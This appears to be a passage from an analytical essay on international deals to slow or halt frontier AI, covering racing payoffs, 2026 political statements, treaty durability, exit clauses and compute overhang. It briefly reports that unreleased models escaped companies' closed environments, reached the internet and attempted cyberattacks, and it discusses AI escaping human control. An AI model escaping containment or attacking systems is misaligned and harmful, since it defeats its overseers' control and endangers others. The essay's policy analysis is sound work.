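With no risk of catastrophe, each country does better by racing, whatever the other does. It gets +10 instead of 0 if the rival stops, and −1 instead of −10 if the rival races. Both therefore race and get −1, although each would get 0 if both stopped. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it remains one when the risk of catastrophe is 5%.

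At a 10% risk of catastrophe, racing alone is worse for a country than a joint stop. The two are equal at a risk of about 9%, where the expected gain from winning, 10 × (1 − p), matches the expected loss from catastrophe, 100 × p. Above that level, a country prefers to stop if its rival also stops. But if the rival races, a country facing a 10% risk still prefers to race, because its expected payoff is −10.9 if it races and −19 if it stops. On these numbers, it would have to be about 89% sure that its rival would stop before it did so itself.

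Inspections can give governments that confidence. They also make a deal possible when governments are less afraid, because a country gains little from cheating if its rival finds out early and rejoins the race. At a 5% risk of catastrophe, cheating isn't worthwhile if inspectors have a better than 43% chance of finding the secret project in time. With no risk of catastrophe, they would need a 91% chance.

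Even without a deal, the threat of sabotage could reduce the reward for racing. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) use the term "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" for a situation in which a state that tried to dominate AI would expect its rivals to disable the project.

The argument for a deal fails if one side thinks the danger is small and expects to win. Suppose the American government gives itself a 70% chance of winning. Without a catastrophe, a race is then worth +3 to it (0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 − 1). It would rather race than accept even a perfectly verified stop, unless it puts the risk of catastrophe above about 3%. Better inspections would not help, because its refusal does not depend on whether China would cheat.

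The model also assumes that both countries value a joint stop equally. China might value it less if the stop left it permanently behind. With a 30% chance of winning, China has an expected payoff of −5 from a race without a catastrophe. If permanent second place is worth −7 to China, it would rather race too.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, thinks shared fear of nuclear war helped persuade governments to accept nuclear inspections that they might otherwise have found too expensive or intrusive. President Kennedy, for example, reportedly put the odds of the Cuban Missile Crisis ending in nuclear war at one in three or higher. Finke assumes that governments negotiating over AI would be about as worried, partly because leading AI figures in both countries have signed a statement about the danger. But those figures do not decide whether their countries join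 treaties.

### What companies and governments said in 2026

According to Finke, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both said at the World Economic Forum in 2026 that they favoured slower development, but they worried that an international agreement might not be feasible. In late July, over 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed the *Pacing the Frontier* letter, asking the US government to support work on "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier". They did not propose a particular cap.

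In August, however, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) described the United States and China as growing further apart on AI governance.

On 12 September Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Hamamoto). Within days the leaders of OpenAI and xAI had also called for a slowdown. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) reports that their calls followed incidents in which unreleased models escaped from companies' closed environments, reached the internet and attempted cyberattacks. The Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) treats the leaders' statements as new commitments. But Hsiao reports that the executive who proposed the slowdown conceded that a verifiable limit between the United States and China might not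 be achievable.

President Trump rejected the idea that same weekend, saying that America had to stay ahead of China. A few days later he wrote that only China was happy about what he called a conspiracy against AI and data centres, and added "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic*). In terms of the model, he stressed the prize for winning and the harm from losing, and gave little weight to the risk of catastrophe.

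At a summit of the BRICS group of emerging economies in New Delhi, Xi Jinping proposed a China-led network for sharing open-source AI with developing countries. The proposal did not directly answer whether China would slow down, but it fits Friedman's description of official Chinese policy, which supports international work on AI safety but insists on national sovereignty, the right to develop and home-grown technology. Countries that came to rely on such a network would have a reason to oppose a ban on new downloadable models.

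The US and Chinese governments were still talking. The Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) reported that fears of catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda for the leaders' next meeting. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng were due to hold talks on 20 September, shortly before a state dinner for Xi.

Trump's position also differed from American public opinion. In polls cited by Hashim and colleagues, 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, and 60% of voters thought AI executives were telling the truth about real dangers. These answers do not show that voters would accept the economic costs of a cap.

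In October the president's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, held its first meeting. It commissioned a report on AI's risks to cybersecurity and biosecurity and on the risk of losing control of models (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*). In early November Trump told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, November 2026, *Trump says AI risks can be managed...*). But on 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, November 2026, *Trump warns against robust regulations...*).

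On 30 November Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, asked nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon be able to improve itself without human direction. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact", according to the Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (November 2026). The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI, none of which is a limit on computing power.

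In early December the United States and China had still not agreed to cap AI. Of the three governments, only Britain mainly cited the fear that makes a joint stop attractive in the model. The United States was mainly concerned about its lead, and China stressed sovereignty and development.

### Where to start

Lifland and colleagues would start by slowing down American companies. They think the US government could require this slowdown today with almost no preparation, although preparation would make the limits cheaper and more effective. They also expect China to slow down, because it would have only weaker American models to copy.

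The drawback of a domestic cap is that the United States would give up something it could have traded, because China would face a slower rival whether or not it signed an agreement. Finke puts the American lead at about seven months, so if Chinese developers kept their present pace, a domestic cap could erase the lead within a year. A cap that lapsed unless China matched it would preserve some American bargaining power, but companies might then prepare for it to lapse.

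Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes in his own name, is fairly pessimistic about both domestic regulation and international limits, though less so about domestic regulation. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), he argues that anyone who admits that survival might require a slowdown should want to be able to slow down. He also worries that badly designed limits could give authoritarian governments an advantage or provoke a backlash without making anyone safer.

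Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026). Britain can wait more easily than the United States, because most of the leading developers are American and a British law would have limited power over them.

Salib argues that China will never accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and that the United States should be ready to threaten trade restrictions to get a deal that binds both countries. In the example above, where China expects −5 from racing and −7 from permanent second place, a trade penalty for racing or a concession for accepting second place, such as access to American research, would change China's choice if it were worth more than 2.

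Recent experience suggests that trade pressure is difficult to use. After the United States restricted exports of Nvidia's H20 chip and then allowed them again, China restricted imports of the chip. Friedman says the Communist Party regards technological self-reliance as essential to its security, so a threat could strengthen China's determination to do without American goods. Lobbying at home can also undermine threats. Forethought points out that Nvidia successfully lobbied the US government to remove export controls on its chips.

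MIRI concentrates on countries outside a deal. A coalition that began with the United States and China would offer members access to its computing clusters for socially beneficial work, and wealthier members would help poorer ones pay for monitoring. Countries that stayed out could not buy advanced chips, and members would ban imports of their AI services. Members would also make it illegal for their citizens to fund, teach or otherwise assist forbidden research anywhere. Without that ban, researchers would have a reason to move abroad, and MIRI thinks even a few could make a large difference to an outside project.

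The import ban also addresses price competition. Companies outside the coalition would not pay to comply with its safety rules, so they could undercut companies inside it, which would then lobby their own governments against joining.

These incentives could work well on most countries, because few can make advanced chips and many depend on trade with the United States or China. But they leave open how the two founders would reach agreement. MIRI's historical examples are also mixed. North Korea left the nuclear treaty and built weapons despite severe sanctions, and one comparable failure would be enough to defeat a halt.

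### What happens when interests change?

Friedman thinks supporters of verification are solving the wrong problem. Inspectors can tell a government whether its rival has broken a rule, but they can't give it a reason to keep the rule after a change of leadership or after new technology alters the balance of power. Governments that fear the same danger may also still disagree about who keeps the lead, who sets the limits and who gets the gains.

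He applies this to Plan A, which offers China access to American algorithms and time to catch up, the terms Washington is most likely to refuse. If the plan instead preserved a large American lead, Beijing would probably see it as containment. Friedman adds that Chinese leaders could fully understand the dangers of superintelligence and still prefer weaker AI under their own control. Forethought, which is broadly sympathetic to Plan A, shares one American worry, that if the deal failed and neither side destroyed its chips, China would be far better placed to win the race than it is today.

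The history of treaties supports Friedman. Finke reviewed eight agreements on weapons and the environment. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. President George W. Bush said the treaty prevented the country from defending itself against terrorists and rogue states. The United States also left the Paris climate agreement, rejoined, and then gave notice again four years later. Neither departure resulted from weak inspections. Russia did allege American violations when it suspended its part in New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' nuclear arsenals, which has since expired.

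A treaty can also keep its members while failing at its purpose. No country has ever withdrawn from the Biological Weapons Convention, but members have repeatedly accused one another of breaking it, and Boris Yeltsin admitted a violation.

The AI Futures Project partly concedes the point. Friedman reports that *AI 2040*'s supplement on deal decline puts the chance that an agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years at about 48%. But verification can remove one common reason for leaving, the suspicion that the other side is cheating. A government that is still worried about AI has less reason to leave if it can see that its rival is complying.

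Scher and colleagues would instead make it hard to gain anything by leaving. A departing country would have to give 12 months' notice and spend that time helping the others make sure it could no longer build or run dangerous AI. Afterwards, the other members could still act against any attempt to develop superintelligence. These terms would protect the halt if governments obeyed them, but could discourage governments from signing. Finke warns that violations are more likely when a treaty leaves its members too little freedom.

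Friedman would build a large agreement gradually. Governments could start with crisis hotlines, notification of large projects, limited inspections of declared civilian clusters and some relief from export controls. They would need domestic laws that survive a change of leader, and concessions that they could reverse. This gradual approach is more realistic politically than the sudden bargain in Plan A. But it takes time, and better algorithms would make a later cap harder to enforce.

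### Deciding when the limits end

A deal can also end because it has achieved its purpose, but Finke found that none of the eight treaties specified when that would be. They mainly describe how a member can leave early.

Finke rated seven possible arrangements for relaxing or ending a cap on training computation. "Accuracy" means how well an arrangement would track whether the danger had fallen, and "sovereignty" means how much freedom it would leave governments.

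| Arrangement | Accuracy | Ease of verification | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No end condition | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A joint global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
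| Conditions set later | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

Progress in safety would be the most accurate guide, but nobody yet knows how to measure it well enough. A government could disagree with a council of experts about which risks matter most or how much risk is acceptable. Tests can also mislead. Finke describes a 2025 system that no tester could break on all ten test cases in about 3,000 hours of trials. When its developers opened it to the public, several people broke it on all ten within five days. A record without incidents is even weaker evidence, because researchers can learn little about more capable models from those kept under a cap. Someone who wanted to keep the cap could also deliberately cause incidents.

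Finke therefore recommends a five-year agreement that sets up a new organisation at the start. During those years the organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the cap. These would cover catastrophic misuse, severe social disruption and AI that escapes human control. If members could not agree on the conditions by the end of the five years, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end. A member could leave earlier after an extraordinary event, with four months' notice.

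Finke bases the four-month notice period on how fast a data centre can be built. The fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to complete. If a country outside the agreement got enough chips to catch up and started building a data centre, members could therefore give notice and return to full development in time. Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of catching up.

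The plan lets governments start before they agree on what "safe" means, but its weakness is the deadline. If every member has to approve the conditions or the extension, a government that wants to race again can refuse both and wait for the deadline. Finke suggests that approval from a chosen group of members could be enough, but that group would surely include the United States and China. A known end date also lets companies prepare for a sudden restart.

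Carlsmith distinguishes stopping progress ("red-lighting") from approving the next step ("green-lighting"). He thinks governments would find it hard to judge each other's safety work jointly without sharing algorithms and other secrets. If a halt can't hold for long, they will have to solve this problem quickly.

### Breakout time and compute overhang

How dangerous a collapse would be depends partly on breakout time, the time a state that abandons the limits would need to build the AI they forbid. A long breakout time gives other governments a chance to respond. Breakout time shrinks if chips accumulate while the limits are in force, creating a stock of unused computing power called a compute overhang.

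Suppose a training cap lasts five years and the number of equally powerful chips doubles every year, because customers still want to use existing models. When the cap ends, there are 32 times as many chips. A country that could have put 100,000 H100s into one training run at the start could then use 3.2 million. At 40% utilisation, this would cut the time needed for a 10²⁷ FLOP training run from about 290 days to nine. If computing power doubled every nine months, in line with the industry's recent growth, it would increase about 100-fold in five years.

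Better algorithms would shorten breakout time further. Under Plan A, researchers publish new methods even when the Consortium forbids companies to use them, so a country that left could adopt all the banned methods at once. Forethought adds that the number of companies and countries able to start a very fast race grows during the 2030s. Each would then have a reason to start first, because it would fear that another was about to do so.

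A halt could still create an overhang. The draft by Scher and colleagues does not itself limit chip production, so if production grew to serve customers, chips would accumulate as they do under Plan A, though probably far more slowly.

A planned ending is less dangerous than a collapse because governments can release the overhang in stages. Finke would raise the ceiling on training gradually as members met the agreed conditions. After a collapse, nobody could enforce the intermediate steps.

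### Which collapse would be worse?

The AI Futures Project prefers Plan A to a halt largely because it expects either deal to be fragile. If the risk were the same every year, a 48% chance of collapse or serious decline over ten years would mean about 6% a year, 28% over five years and 73% over twenty. A halt that had to last for decades would probably fail on those numbers, though the constant rate is a simplification and the 48% is a judgement.

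*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the scenario's authors, argues that the length of a slowdown matters less than the safety work done during it. More capable models could do much of that work. Research on today's models might also be of little use for later ones, just as most safety results from a long pause before the Transformer was invented wouldn't have applied to today's systems. With plenty of chips, companies could also use safer but less efficient methods.

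On this view, a halt that breaks after ten years returns the world to the same race, with little gained from the delay. *AI 2040* says that even a well-run halt "would plausibly collapse within a decade or so", as quoted in *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*. It cites the START nuclear treaties, which fell apart after about thirty years. That example fits the claim poorly, because thirty years is three times as long as Plan A needs and might be long enough for a halt to succeed. Astral Codex Ten cites another precedent, the Iran nuclear deal, which lasted barely two years.

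*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* also puts the risk that a covert project overtakes Plan A, or is about to, at around 20%. It rates the breakdown of the deal as a bigger danger overall. It gives a well-executed ten-year Plan A a 95% chance of leading to a great future. It gives 50% to a crude slowdown of the same length, enforced by harsh compute caps with no exception for safety research, and 20% to no slowdown. Lifland's median for Plan A is only 42%, according to Hamamoto, because it allows for poor execution. The gap between 95% and 42% suggests that Plan A's advantage depends heavily on governments carrying out a complicated plan well. A halt is simpler, and the AI Futures Project accepts that inexpert regulators would be less likely to mishandle it.

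In a September 2026 online discussion, *What's the plan for Plan A legislation?*, one participant thought recent events favoured a halt and asked why campaigners should not use that momentum. Another replied that a ban on all progress could not last for millennia, and that the world would face the same choice when it ended, possibly with a stronger China. But a halt doesn't have to last that long if researchers learn to build superintelligence safely. The AI Futures Project thinks the best versions of a halt would plan to resume after several years spent working out a safe path.

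Some supporters of a halt suggest the more drastic step of dismantling the chip supply. Governments could destroy many of the existing AI chips, the most advanced factories and the machines that equip them, and disperse the teams that know how to rebuild them. A country that left the deal would then have few chips, and rebuilding the industry could take years even for people who knew it was possible. The race would resume, but other governments would have time to negotiate or intervene.

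Destroying AI chips and the factories that make them would make a halt more stable but would require very large sacrifices. The same factories make processors for phones and computers, and China would have to destroy its own manufacturing chain while trusting that nobody had hidden the equipment to build a new one. Covert projects would also matter more, because a secret cluster of 100,000 chips could be among the most powerful once the world had given up its chips.

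Forethought suggests a course between the halt and Plan A, in which governments would stop the growth of computing power but let AI improve slowly through better software. This avoids much of the overhang, and governments could switch to Plan A later by allowing more chips. Switching the other way would mean destroying data centres and factories that their economies had come to depend on. The main drawbacks are that new software is harder to keep from covert projects than new chips are, and that the resulting models may be harder to understand and control. Forethought leans towards starting this way but is not sure which approach is safer.
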